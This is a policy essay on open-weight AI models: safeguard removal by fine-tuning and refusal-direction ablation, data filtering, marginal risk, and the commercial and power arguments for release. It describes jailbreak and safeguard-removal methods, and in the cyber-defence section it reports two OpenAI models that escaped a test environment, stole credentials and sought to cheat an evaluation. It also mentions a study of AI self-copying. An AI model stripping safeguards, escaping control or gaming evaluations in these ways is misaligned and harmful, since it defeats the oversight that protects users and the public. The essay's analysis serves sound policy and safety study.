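A model's training to refuse harmful requests comes with its weights, but fine-tuning can remove it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews several experiments, including one in which researchers undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for less than $200 of computing. Even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken the safeguards, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may damage them by accident. A common explanation is that safety training changes how a model tends to respond but removes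 little of the information it learned earlier.

Although few people have the hardware to modify the largest models, one skilled group can do it and publish the result for everyone else. Casper and his co-authors count thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Users without the hardware to run such a model have to rent it. This restores some oversight because a hosting company can turn customers away, but only if the company checks what its customers are doing.

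Closed models have the same weaknesses to a lesser degree. Users sometimes get forbidden answers from them, and researchers have removed safeguards through the fine-tuning services some developers sell. But the developer can inspect the data customers submit and cut off those who misuse the service. Open weights can also make closed models less safe. In 2023, researchers used two open-weight models to find text that made those models comply with harmful requests, and the same text worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude.

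### Filtering the training data

If a model never learned something dangerous, fine-tuning has no hidden knowledge to restore. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats.

Their filter worked in two stages. A program searched each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and kept those with fewer than two matches, which were more than 90% of the documents. A small language model then judged the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the pretraining data, including a lot of harmless biology.

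The team measured knowledge related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself, to avoid handling dangerous material. The standard test, WMDP-Bio, has four answers per question, and always choosing the longest gets 46% right. The researchers therefore used two stricter versions, one of which never shows the model the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

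The team then attacked the models and compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful topics:

| Attack | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless text | Resists | Fails quickly |
| Fine-tuning on text about biological threats | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| Giving the model a text that contains the answer | Fails | Resists |
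| Both fine-tuning on threats and giving the text | Fails | Fails |

Combining the two defences covered some of the weaknesses of each, but no model withstood the last attack. That failure matters because many models can now search the web. Still, O'Brien and his co-authors note that if a search tool can find the information, a person could probably find it without the model.

Ten thousand steps is over ten times what earlier defences withstood, but running that many is still cheap. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien's team thinks an attacker's main difficulty would be getting suitable text. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and collecting dangerous material could take rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how much this would hinder an attacker.

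The models were also small and weak. They were trained on 550 billion tokens, less than a tenth of Olmo 3's mix. The test covered facts rather than the ability to carry out a project. Filtering seems to work better for removing precise scientific knowledge than for removing general tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models did not consistently become harder to misuse.

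It is least clear whether filtering could work for hacking. Casper and his co-authors list this as an open question because knowing how to attack computer systems is so closely tied to knowing how to defend them. A model that can find a flaw in a program for its owner to repair can find the same flaw for an attacker to exploit. The best evidence against the second premise therefore comes from biology and doesn't carry over easily to cyberattacks.

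### Tamper resistance and unsolved problems

Other researchers try to change a finished model so that it is harder to fine-tune for harm. The developers of these methods often report that their safeguards withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples, but when other teams test them, the best survive only several hundred steps. Those that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable or less fluent. Casper's team accepts that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the aim is to make removing it expensive and slow.

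The team describes 16 unsolved technical problems in five areas. These are some of them:

- Training data: researchers can't predict which abilities a model will get from which text, so a dangerous ability might still emerge from harmless documents.
- Training methods: no known safeguard both survives fine-tuning and stops a model from using harmful information that a user gives it.
- Testing: there is no standard set of modifications to try before release, and trying all of them would cost too much.
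- Staged release: a developer could keep part of the model on its own servers, but nobody knows how easily users could reconstruct the missing part.
- Tracing: marks that identify a model's output can vanish after ordinary changes such as quantization or fine-tuning.

Developers say little about such work. Casper and his co-authors read the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of language models from 2025. For six of the families, developers mentioned selecting data for safety, sometimes in a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported testing the effects of tampering with its model, and no developer mentioned training for tamper resistance. Some developers may have done more than they documented.

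### Marginal risk

The first two premises are true of nearly every open-weight model, including many that worry no one, so the dispute is mostly about the other two. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) propose judging a release by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method. The right-hand column below applies them to an invented case of email fraud.

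| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | Fraudsters use an open-weight model to write emails tailored to a company's staff |
| Assess the existing risk | They already write such emails by hand or with other software |
| Assess the existing defences | The company has spam filters and requires two people to approve large payments |
| Show the marginal risk | Test whether the model's emails deceive more people or cost less to produce |
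| Assess how hard the added risk is to defend against | Check whether the filters and the payment rule still work |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | The test assumes that fraudsters can't easily get the same help from a closed model |

If the second approver stops most false payments no matter how well written the email is, the marginal risk is low. It would be higher for a company that doesn't require a second approver.

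Kapoor and his co-authors reviewed studies of misuse and found too little research to establish the marginal risk for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Researchers often disagreed because they had examined different steps under different assumptions. For instance, a study showing that a model can explain how to handle a pathogen doesn't establish marginal risk unless someone also checks what a library or search engine would have provided.

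The marginal risk of releasing a capable model's weights depends on what the model is compared with. Compared with a search engine, it may add a great deal of risk. Compared with an equally capable closed model, it adds little if attackers can get past the closed model's safeguards, so the marginal risk grows as closed developers get better at preventing misuse.

The US government reached a similar view in 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency that advises the president, published a report on powerful models with widely available weights. The report concluded, as *MAIAM* recounts, that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, and it recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor risks and act as capabilities grew. The conclusion was explicitly provisional, and the models it considered are now far behind the frontier,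 so it does not establish that open weights are safe today.

The NTIA's approach puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. In the expert review, Bengio and colleagues describe the difficulty with this as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Waiting is riskier with open weights because evidence of harm may arrive only after the weights are public, when the release can't be reversed.

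### Evidence on added harm

OpenAI tested the third premise before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as a well-equipped attacker and fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cyberattacks, they trained it to solve hacking puzzles with programming tools.

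They then compared these versions with other models:

- The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, OpenAI's closed model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which its Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for rating dangerous abilities, requires stronger safeguards.
- Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but did not substantially advance the frontier. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open-weight model already scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests.

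This is a much better test than questioning the model as released, since attackers can fine-tune it too. OpenAI also used its own training tools, which are probably better than most attackers'. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and people may find better ways to draw out the model's abilities later. The comparison with o3 is also weaker than it looks. OpenAI could monitor o3's users, so a somewhat less capable open-weight model could still cause more harm.

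Testing a model on its own doesn't show whether it helps people do more. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues, is the largest public randomised trial of whether it does. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet. About 5% of the group with models and 7% of the group without them completed the core tasks, so the models made no measurable difference to the main result. The group with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but chance could explain this.

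Only four people in one group and five in the other finished, so the trial cannot rule out a moderate effect. It does suggest that good scores on biology tests overstate how much a model helps a beginner in a real laboratory. The models in the trial date from mid-2025, but the result is still somewhat relevant to open weights, because by April 2026 Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored higher on Epoch AI's general index than GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. The trial is weaker evidence about newer models or trained biologists.

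The clearest documented misuse involves images. Casper and his co-authors report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The third premise is hard to deny here, because the modified generators produce images that a monitored service would try to block. But these generators are already public and don't need frontier abilities, so withholding the next large language model would not affect them.

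For text models, researchers have found versions fine-tuned for malicious tasks, but there is little evidence of the resulting damage. Bengio and colleagues report, largely from AI companies' security analyses, that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in cyberattacks. A company can detect misuse of its own service, but not of weights that someone runs on a private server. The record therefore probably understates misuse of open-weight models, and nobody knows by how much.

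### When small increases accumulate

A regulator who judges each release against the models already available can approve a series of releases that nobody would have approved together. Suppose each new model raises the number of successful attacks by 10%, and the regulator allows any release that adds less than 15%. Every model passes, but after five releases there are 1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61 times as many attacks, and after ten there are about 2.6 times as many.

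Tse et al. take this objection from the *International AI Safety Report* and recommend that developers periodically review the combined effect of past releases. The gpt-oss tests show how the problem could arise. OpenAI found that the model "may marginally increase biological capabilities" among open-weight models, and the next developer could then include gpt-oss in its own baseline.

One remedy is to compare every release with the tools available on a fixed date. This would show the total increase, but it would also count harm that earlier releases had made possible against the latest developer. Withholding a model prevents little if others already offer the same ability. A fixed baseline is therefore more useful to a government setting rules for all developers than to a company deciding whether to release one model.

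### Using the lag to prepare

The harm from a release also depends on how well others have prepared for it. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability first, its developer can limit access and let trusted defenders use it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Those defenders can look for flaws in important software and fix them before an open-weight model with the same ability appears. On this view, the lag between closed and open models makes later release safer, and closed developers provide early warning of dangerous abilities.

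OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gives a dated example. On 1 September 2026, as the company described in *Path to Astra*, it became the first OpenAI model rated "Critical" for cyber capability, the level above High. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework reserves this level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute measured a cyber lag of 4 to 7 months in July, and Epoch AI one of 6 to 7 months in October. Adding these to the date of the rating gives:

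| Estimate of the lag | Date for a comparable open-weight model |
|---|---|
| 4 to 7 months | 1 January to 1 April 2027 |
| 6 to 7 months | 1 March to 1 April 2027 |

These dates are only an extrapolation. The lags measure how long open-weight models took to reach earlier levels on particular tests, and the next level could take more or less time. A Critical rating is also a company's judgement about a threshold, not a test score, so an open-weight model might reach the threshold while scoring below Astra, or match Astra on a benchmark and still fail against well-defended systems. Astra presumably had its abilities before OpenAI rated it, so the lag could be counted from an earlier date. A developer that builds a comparable model may also decide not to publish its weights.

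A hospital or a power company would still be sensible to plan for the earlier date, since preparing three months too soon costs less than preparing three months too late. Whether the time is enough depends on how quickly fixes spread. Seger and her co-authors draw here on work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who ask several questions about any publication that could help both attackers and defenders:

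- Would either side have obtained the knowledge anyway?
- Can each side understand and use it?
- How many more people will work on defences as a result?
- Do effective fixes exist?
- How hard is it to get the fixes to everyone who needs them?

For ordinary software, publication often favours defenders, because a programmer can fix a flaw and send out the fix automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively expected publication to favour attackers more as AI models became more capable. Cyberattacks fall somewhere in between, because a model may help to find and fix a flaw within hours, but many organisations run old software that they rarely update.

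Biological risks are harder to defend against quickly. Defences such as checking orders for synthetic DNA need agreements among companies and governments, and a few months may not be long enough to put them in place. The lag helps only if people use it to prepare. Bengio and colleagues found that known spending on society's ability to withstand AI-related harm was small compared with investment in AI, and that there was little evidence about which measures work.

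### Weighing the harm against the benefits

The fourth premise requires a comparison with what the developer would do instead. Few developers would lock the model away entirely. They could sell access through an API, admit selected researchers, or release the model in stages. Keeping the weights private is the better choice when

*H*ₒ − *H*ᵣ > *B*ₒ − *B*ᵣ,

where *H* is the expected harm, *B* is the benefit, and the subscripts stand for open and restricted release. Seger and her co-authors think that restricted access can provide many of the benefits people want from openness, including outside testing, which makes the right-hand side smaller. Those who value research without the developer's permission will put it higher.

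The left-hand side is even harder to estimate because it may consist mainly of a small chance of a disaster. If a release adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of $100 billion in damage, the expected harm is $100 million; if the chance is 1 in 100,000, it is $1 million. No existing test can distinguish these probabilities, so people can agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether to release the model.

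Because of this uncertainty, Tse and colleagues call for a wider margin of safety. In their framework, an ability that would be acceptable in a closed model can be too dangerous in an open-weight one, because the developer loses most of its means of control. They sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Green models can go straight to open release, yellow models need restricted or staged access, and red models stay unreleased until a new assessment finds the risk acceptable. Models well below the frontier need only light checks.

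Z.ai's role in writing this matters because the company publishes some of the most capable open-weight models and has a commercial interest in continuing to do so. The framework presents Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of staging. Selected security partners tested the model first, wider access and an API followed, and Z.ai published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. This gave the partners time to find problems while Z.ai could still respond to them. After publication, Z.ai had no more control over copies of the weights than if it had released them on the first day.

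## The safety argument for release

Supporters of open release think that a developer's loss of control over its model can make AI safer. They include the signatories of Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and 21 other organisations first signed with Nvidia on 24 July. The signatories concede that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They make four claims in favour of release:

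- Research: outsiders need the weights to study how models work and why they fail.
- Scrutiny: many independent users find more faults than one company does.
- Defence: people who protect computer systems get tools they can run privately, without a provider's permission.
- Power: release keeps control of AI from concentrating in a few companies or states.

### Research on model weights

With API access, a researcher can study a model's answers but not the calculations behind them. Arditi and colleagues needed those calculations for *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). A model turns each request into long lists of numbers as it processes it. The researchers averaged these lists over many harmful requests and over many harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The difference is a direction *r* in the model's internal space. Scaling *r*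 to length 1 and removing it from every list *x*,

*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *r*) *r*,

made the models largely stop refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones. This worked in all 13 open-weight chat models that the team tested, the largest with 72 billion weights. It suggests that safety training had left refusal dependent on one rather fragile feature.

Access to weights also enabled Zou, Wang and colleagues to find text that got past the safeguards of GPT-4, Bard and Claude in 2023. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, they used the weights of two open models to calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely. Their software made the most promising changes and repeated the calculation many times. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic learned of a weakness in their own models through this research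 on open ones.

Final weights don't show which part of training produced a feature such as the refusal direction. With Olmo 3's checkpoints and data, researchers can find the text that came just before the feature appeared, change it, and rerun that part of training. The experiments on filtering out text about biological threats also required control of the training data. But The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, describes most of the Olmo models as smaller, and Smith and colleagues note that fully open projects get less attention and use than large corporate models.

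The strongest objection is that the same discoveries help people remove safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes "abliteration" as a way of removing a model's safety constraints. It usually works by deleting the refusal direction. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, published on 27 July, chief executive Dario Amodei disputes the signatories' view that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and considers the opposite at least as likely.

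Some important research can also be done without downloading a model's weights. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. Explaining this result, however, requires looking inside a model.

Open weights have helped safety research, but that doesn't mean every new release will. Researchers can already study refusal in dozens of public models. A more capable model adds most when it behaves in ways older models do not, for instance if it can recognise that someone is testing it. Supporters of release ask critics to show a new model's marginal risk, so they should be willing to show its marginal benefit to research.

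### The comparison with open-source software

The letter's signatories argue that open-source software showed "that transparency can be more secure than obscurity". Transparency improves security only if someone finds a fault, someone repairs it, and users install the repair. Models differ from software at each of these steps.

Nobody can read a model's weights as programmers read source code, so people mostly find faults by testing how the model behaves. This often works without the weights, as when outsiders chatting with GPT-4o discovered that it flattered users. Weights help more when the developer has published little about a model's risks. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of OpenAI's gpt-oss, without presenting comparable safety tests. Anyone with enough hardware could test those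 models independently, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

Most models get little scrutiny. Linåker and colleagues cite a finding that 1% of the models on Hugging Face receive 99% of downloads. They also cite studies that found that users gather around a new model but soon move to a newer one, and that contributors mostly try to improve a model's performance. Software maintainers, by contrast, spend much of their time fixing bugs and adding features. To fix a flaw in a model, its developer has to train it further and check that the change hasn't damaged something else, because there is no faulty line of code to correct.

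Developers cannot make anyone install a correction, and how much this matters depends on who suffers from the fault:

- Suppose a company uses an open-weight model to sort its email, and hidden text in a message can make the model forward private files. The company suffers, so it has every reason to install a correction. It can also fine-tune the model itself without waiting for the developer.
- Suppose instead that a certain phrase makes the model explain how to build a weapon. The people who want those instructions will keep the old version.

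The comparison with software works well for the first kind of fault but fails for the second. A company with a closed model can correct both kinds on its own servers, for all users at once.

People who find a flaw in software often tell its maintainers privately and publish the details once a repair is available. That delay protects software users, but publishing a flaw in an open-weight model can endanger the public even after a repair, because someone may have kept an old copy. Many testers together will probably find more faults in an open-weight model than its developer did, and customers can use that information to choose a better model, but finding a dangerous fault does not remove it from copies people already have.

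### Evidence from cyber defence

The best evidence that defenders need models they can run themselves is an attack on Hugging Face over the weekend of 11 July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads. The attacker, a system of AI agents, then collected login credentials and moved through several of the company's internal clusters.

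Hugging Face wanted AI agents to reconstruct an attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading closed models through their APIs, including Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*. The requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The company reports that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left its systems.

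The attackers turned out to be two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, that had escaped from a test environment and were searching for information to help them cheat in an evaluation. This supports the signatories' warning that closed models are not inherently safe, since the attack didn't require anyone to download weights.

This is still a single incident, described by a company whose business depends on open models. The open-weight model, GLM-5.2, also had a narrower role than some headlines suggested. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that the company used it to contain the attack, but in its own disclosure the company credits the model with the forensic analysis and lists containment measures, such as closing the weaknesses and replacing credentials, separately. Hugging Face said it did not treat the episode as an argument against safeguards on hosted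 models. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack.

Special access to closed models might have solved part of the problem. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* names two programmes that restrict the most capable cyber models to approved users, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing. On 21 July, ten days after the weekend of the attack began, OpenAI announced that it had admitted Hugging Face to its programme. Earlier admission might have kept Hugging Face's requests from being blocked, but the credentials would still have left its own servers. Smaller organisations may never be invited.

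Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for more powerful, unrestricted models for "all defenders (not just a few selected ones)". CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* quotes Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, who drew the opposite conclusion. He wants American companies to keep their safeguards and give different users different levels of access.

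Attackers get the same models, and which side gains more depends on the task. Analysing the log of a break-in mainly helps the victim. Building an exploit helps both sides, but the attacker needs only one that works. Amodei thinks biology would strongly favour attackers, because a sufficiently capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while defences would take years. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, to show how long a defence takes even in the best case. His scenario is a forecast, and he wants testing to settle the question. Hugging Face's experience is not evidence against it, because vaccinating a population takes much longer than changing an organisation's passwords, which can be done within hours.

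Small models may also pose a risk. In a study of 12 October 2026, Anthropic examined how AI might copy itself between internet-connected household devices. Centrum.cz's *Otevřené modely AI nikdo nevypne, varuje Anthropic* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion weights managed some of the steps, though no model in the study could spread reliably by itself. Models of that size run on ordinary hardware, so a hosting company would have little chance of noticing misuse.

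Some defensive tools give attackers little help, so releasing them is much easier to justify than releasing a model that can break into a company's network. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, for example, check text against rules that the user writes. A forum could change its policy on threats and apply it at once, without retraining the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases gpt-oss-safeguard open source models for flexible AI safety* reports that users can also see how the models reach their decisions.

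### Open weights and the concentration of power

The argument about power runs as follows:

1. Whoever controls the most capable AI may gain great economic, political and military power.
2. If only a few companies or governments have such models, others will struggle to hold them to account.
3. Publishing the weights gives many other people a capable model that nobody can take away.
4. Concentrated control is more dangerous than the misuse that wide access makes possible.

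A main objection to release is that a developer cannot recall a dangerous model. Under the third premise, this is also an advantage, because the developer cannot cut off a newspaper, an opposition party or a foreign hospital that uses the model. A closed provider can cut off users at any time, either by its own choice or because a government orders it to.

Access to the weights also gives users some power over a model's values. Smith and colleagues mention that users found DeepSeek's model would not discuss Tiananmen Square. Someone with the weights can try to train this restriction away, whereas a customer of a hosted model has to accept the provider's decision. Few people will do this themselves, but others can use the versions they release. Kaffee and Longpre (2025) argue in *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* that a single repackaged model can influence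 adoption as much as a major original one. They also think that leadership among open models can change within one generation, as it did when Chinese developers rose in 2025.

Paris and Rismani's objection about computing power applies here too. A university with 64 accelerators, the minimum Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, could run one copy, while a cloud company with 100,000 could run about 1,560. The company could therefore do far more work with the same model. Release spreads access to a model more evenly than it spreads the power that comes from using it at scale.

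Large companies can also benefit from openness without giving up much control. Smith and colleagues cite PyTorch, a widely used set of tools for building AI, which Meta originally developed. Whoever controls such a platform can influence the methods and tests that everyone else uses. Smith and colleagues think API-only access makes concentration worse, but selective openness can still leave the important decisions with the same companies.

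Amodei objects because his main worry is that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than America's and use them for military superiority or repression. The most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security service. Publishing a weaker model would do little to restrain that government, which could download it too.

Wide access gives capable models to criminals as well as to newspapers and hospitals, and society has to defend itself against misuse. Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, argues that restrictions may favour large AI companies and will not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers. This is a fair warning, but unsophisticated attackers are far more numerous, and stopping them would still prevent a lot of harm.

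The safety argument for release is strongest where the danger is dependence on a supplier. A country whose hospitals can run an older open-weight model is better off than one whose hospitals stop working when a foreign company closes an account. The argument is much weaker when release is meant to check a company or state that keeps a better model to itself. It also depends on a judgement about misuse that will change as models become more capable.

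### Getting the benefits without publishing weights

Developers have several ways to provide some of these benefits and keep more control:

- Structured access: the developer keeps the weights on its servers and gives different users different permissions. A verified security company might get answers about exploits that the model refuses to give others.
- Researcher access programmes: selected outsiders get more than ordinary customers, such as a version without filters or measurements of the model's internal activity.
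- Gated weights: approved organisations receive the weights and run the model on their own machines.
- Delayed release: the developer publishes the weights after a period of testing or after defenders have had time to prepare.

| Method | Research | Scrutiny | Defence | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured access | Partly: behaviour and some fine-tuning | Yes, with central repairs | Partly: not private, and needs permission | No |
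| Researcher access | Mostly, for those selected | Partly: fewer testers, but deeper tests | No | No |
| Gated weights | Yes, for those approved | Partly: fewer testers | Yes, for those approved | A little |
| Delayed release | Yes, but later | Yes, but later | Yes, but later, and attackers benefit too | Partly, with an older model |

Research is the easiest benefit of release to provide without publishing the weights. Arditi's team could run its experiment on a developer's servers and receive only the averages, without its own copy of the weights. But the developer would have to agree to the experiment, and the researchers would have to trust that it ran on the right model. A developer could also turn away critics, so the earlier proposal for a neutral board to choose the researchers is sensible.

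Gated weights would meet the needs of a defender like Hugging Face, which could then run a leading model privately. But the weights can leak from any recipient, as those of Meta's first Llama model did. Gated release is more plausible for twenty organisations with good security than for thousands of researchers.

Anthropic used both restriction and delay for Claude Mythos. KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* reports that the company released a version to the public several months after the restricted launch. Anthropic kept the weights private throughout, but a developer could follow the same schedule and publish them at the end.

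Delaying the release of a model's weights protects people only until another developer releases a similar open-weight model. Suppose a company waits 12 months to publish the weights of a model that is very good at hacking. If open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber capability, a rival will probably have published a similar model by then, so the company's release would add little risk or benefit.

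Under all of these methods the developer still decides who gets the model or when, so none of them does much to limit the developer's power. Someone who mainly wants research and better defences could reasonably accept a good system of restricted access for the most dangerous models. Anyone who rejects such a system because they distrust the companies running it would have to argue that independence from those companies is worth the added misuse.

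### What the main organisations support

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the most, as its Olmo 3 release shows. None of its models is near the frontier, so the institute has not had to decide whether to publish one that can hack as well as Mythos.

Hugging Face and Meta both signed the July letter. Its signatories oppose "premature restrictions" on open models and want protections tied to demonstrated harms. That standard is hard to apply to weights, since a harm may be demonstrated only after release. Delangue's call for unrestricted models goes further than the letter. Linåker and colleagues quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that Llama will become better as more people use it, a reason for publishing the model that has little to do with safety.

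OpenAI wasn't among the first 25 signatories but had joined by 27 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted in early 2025 that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. OpenAI published gpt-oss that August, but it keeps its most capable models closed and requires stronger safeguards for Astra. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* mentions an unattributed claim that OpenAI still lobbies against open weights.

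Anthropic did not sign. Amodei denies that the company has ever advocated a ban, and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He accepts that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control. Guillaume Princen, who runs Anthropic's business outside the United States, was more critical in October 2026, telling Bloomberg that open models carry more risk "by definition". Bergen and Mackenzie note in *Open-source AI models carry more cybersecurity risks* that Anthropic faces growing competition from such models abroad.

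Amodei wants governments to require cyber, biological and alignment tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release, and to exempt weaker ones. He thinks the tests should determine whether open models pose a greater risk, and that China would have to take part for the system to work. He does not specify which results should stop a developer from publishing the weights.

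## The competitive arguments for and against release

Training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody has to pay for weights that anyone can download. Companies that publish weights anyway usually hope to earn money from something else. Governments also have a stake in release, because both the United States and China want other countries to build on their models.

### How a company can profit from free weights

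A company that gives its weights away can gain in several ways:

- Free weights push down prices for rivals that make their living by selling access to models.
- People who run the model need chips or cloud computing, which the company may sell.
- Outside programmers find faults in the model, write tools for it and get used to working with it.
- The company's formats may become standard, which makes its next model easier to adopt.

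Hindustan Times' *China's Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley* compares open release with Android, the free operating system that Google uses to distribute its search engine, YouTube and other money-making products.

The company also gives something up. Other hosts can sell the same model, so it earns less per query, and rivals can study the weights and catch up. Leaving aside the value of its lead, release pays when

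*c* × Δ*Q* > *L*,

where *L* is the profit it loses on selling the model, Δ*Q* is the extra use that release brings, and *c* is what it earns from related products for each extra query. Suppose a company makes $1 million a day from a closed model. After release, competition from other hosts cuts this to $200,000, but people send the model 900 million more queries a day. The company comes out ahead if it earns more than $800,000 ÷ 900 million, or about 0.09 cents, on each of them. A chip maker can earn this wherever the model runs on its chips, whereas a cloud company earns it only on its own servers. A company with nothing else to sell needs some other benefit.

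Free open-weight models seem to take business from closed developers. Revolut, a British financial company, moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models and says its coding costs fell by 90%, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* The wider effect on prices is harder to isolate. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026) reports that the average price per token on OpenRouter fell by 83% between early January and mid-November 2026, while customers used 44 times as many tokens and spent 7.6 times as much. Those figures include closed models, so open weights may account for only part of the fall in price.

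### What individual developers did

Nvidia has the simplest reason to publish weights because it sells chips to people who run almost any model. It can profit from the popularity of Qwen models as well as its own Nemotron models, and it plans to expand the Nemotron family. Amazon, which rents out computing power, presented its first open-weight model in December 2026. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint, told CNBC that open models may bring such companies cloud and hardware business, but that lasting revenue from the models is still uncertain.

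Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it lost few sales by publishing Llama. But the release helped its competitors. Many Chinese developers built their first language models on Llama and its architecture (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). Lambert and Brand found that by December 2024 the best Chinese open-weight model had passed the best American one on Arena, a website where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them.

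Meta then kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026 and published the weights of Muse Glimmer in August. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) links to Muse Glimmer as an example of a model that runs on a personal device. A company that had started to value its technical lead more might well publish small models and keep its best one closed. But these two decisions don't establish Meta's motive, and safety or the cost of training may also have played a part.

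Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it should profit if people who like Qwen rent its servers to run it, but it gets publicity and no direct income when companies run Qwen elsewhere without paying. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models on servers in the United States to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer anything.

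Alibaba has alternated between open and restricted releases. It put restrictive licences on some sizes of Qwen 2.5, then released Qwen 3 under Apache 2.0. In spring 2026 it kept its best model closed, apparently for business reasons, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* By September, Hedlin was listing Qwen3.8 among the most capable open-weight models.

DeepSeek has no comparable cloud business and gained mainly in reputation, which Meinhardt and her co-authors describe as an important motive for researchers at Chinese laboratories. Its R1 model attracted users because it was free, adaptable and cheap to run, though it was not the best at everything. DeepSeek's success also put pressure on others to publish weights. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's most prominent advocates of closed models, released Ernie 4.5 openly in June 2025.

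Low prices do not show that open release is profitable for such companies. In a joint report with the Select Committee on China, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) says that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and rely on state investment funds and subsidised computing. The committees see new licence terms for large commercial users, such as those in Kimi K3's licence, as the start of an attempt to make money.

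A lead in adoption can disappear quickly, as Mistral's did. Its first models dominated open-weight use in 2023 and early 2024, but customers had little reason to stay when Llama and then Qwen improved. Lambert and Brand found that OpenAI's gpt-oss models overtook Mistral's in adoption, although Mistral had been publishing weights for much longer.

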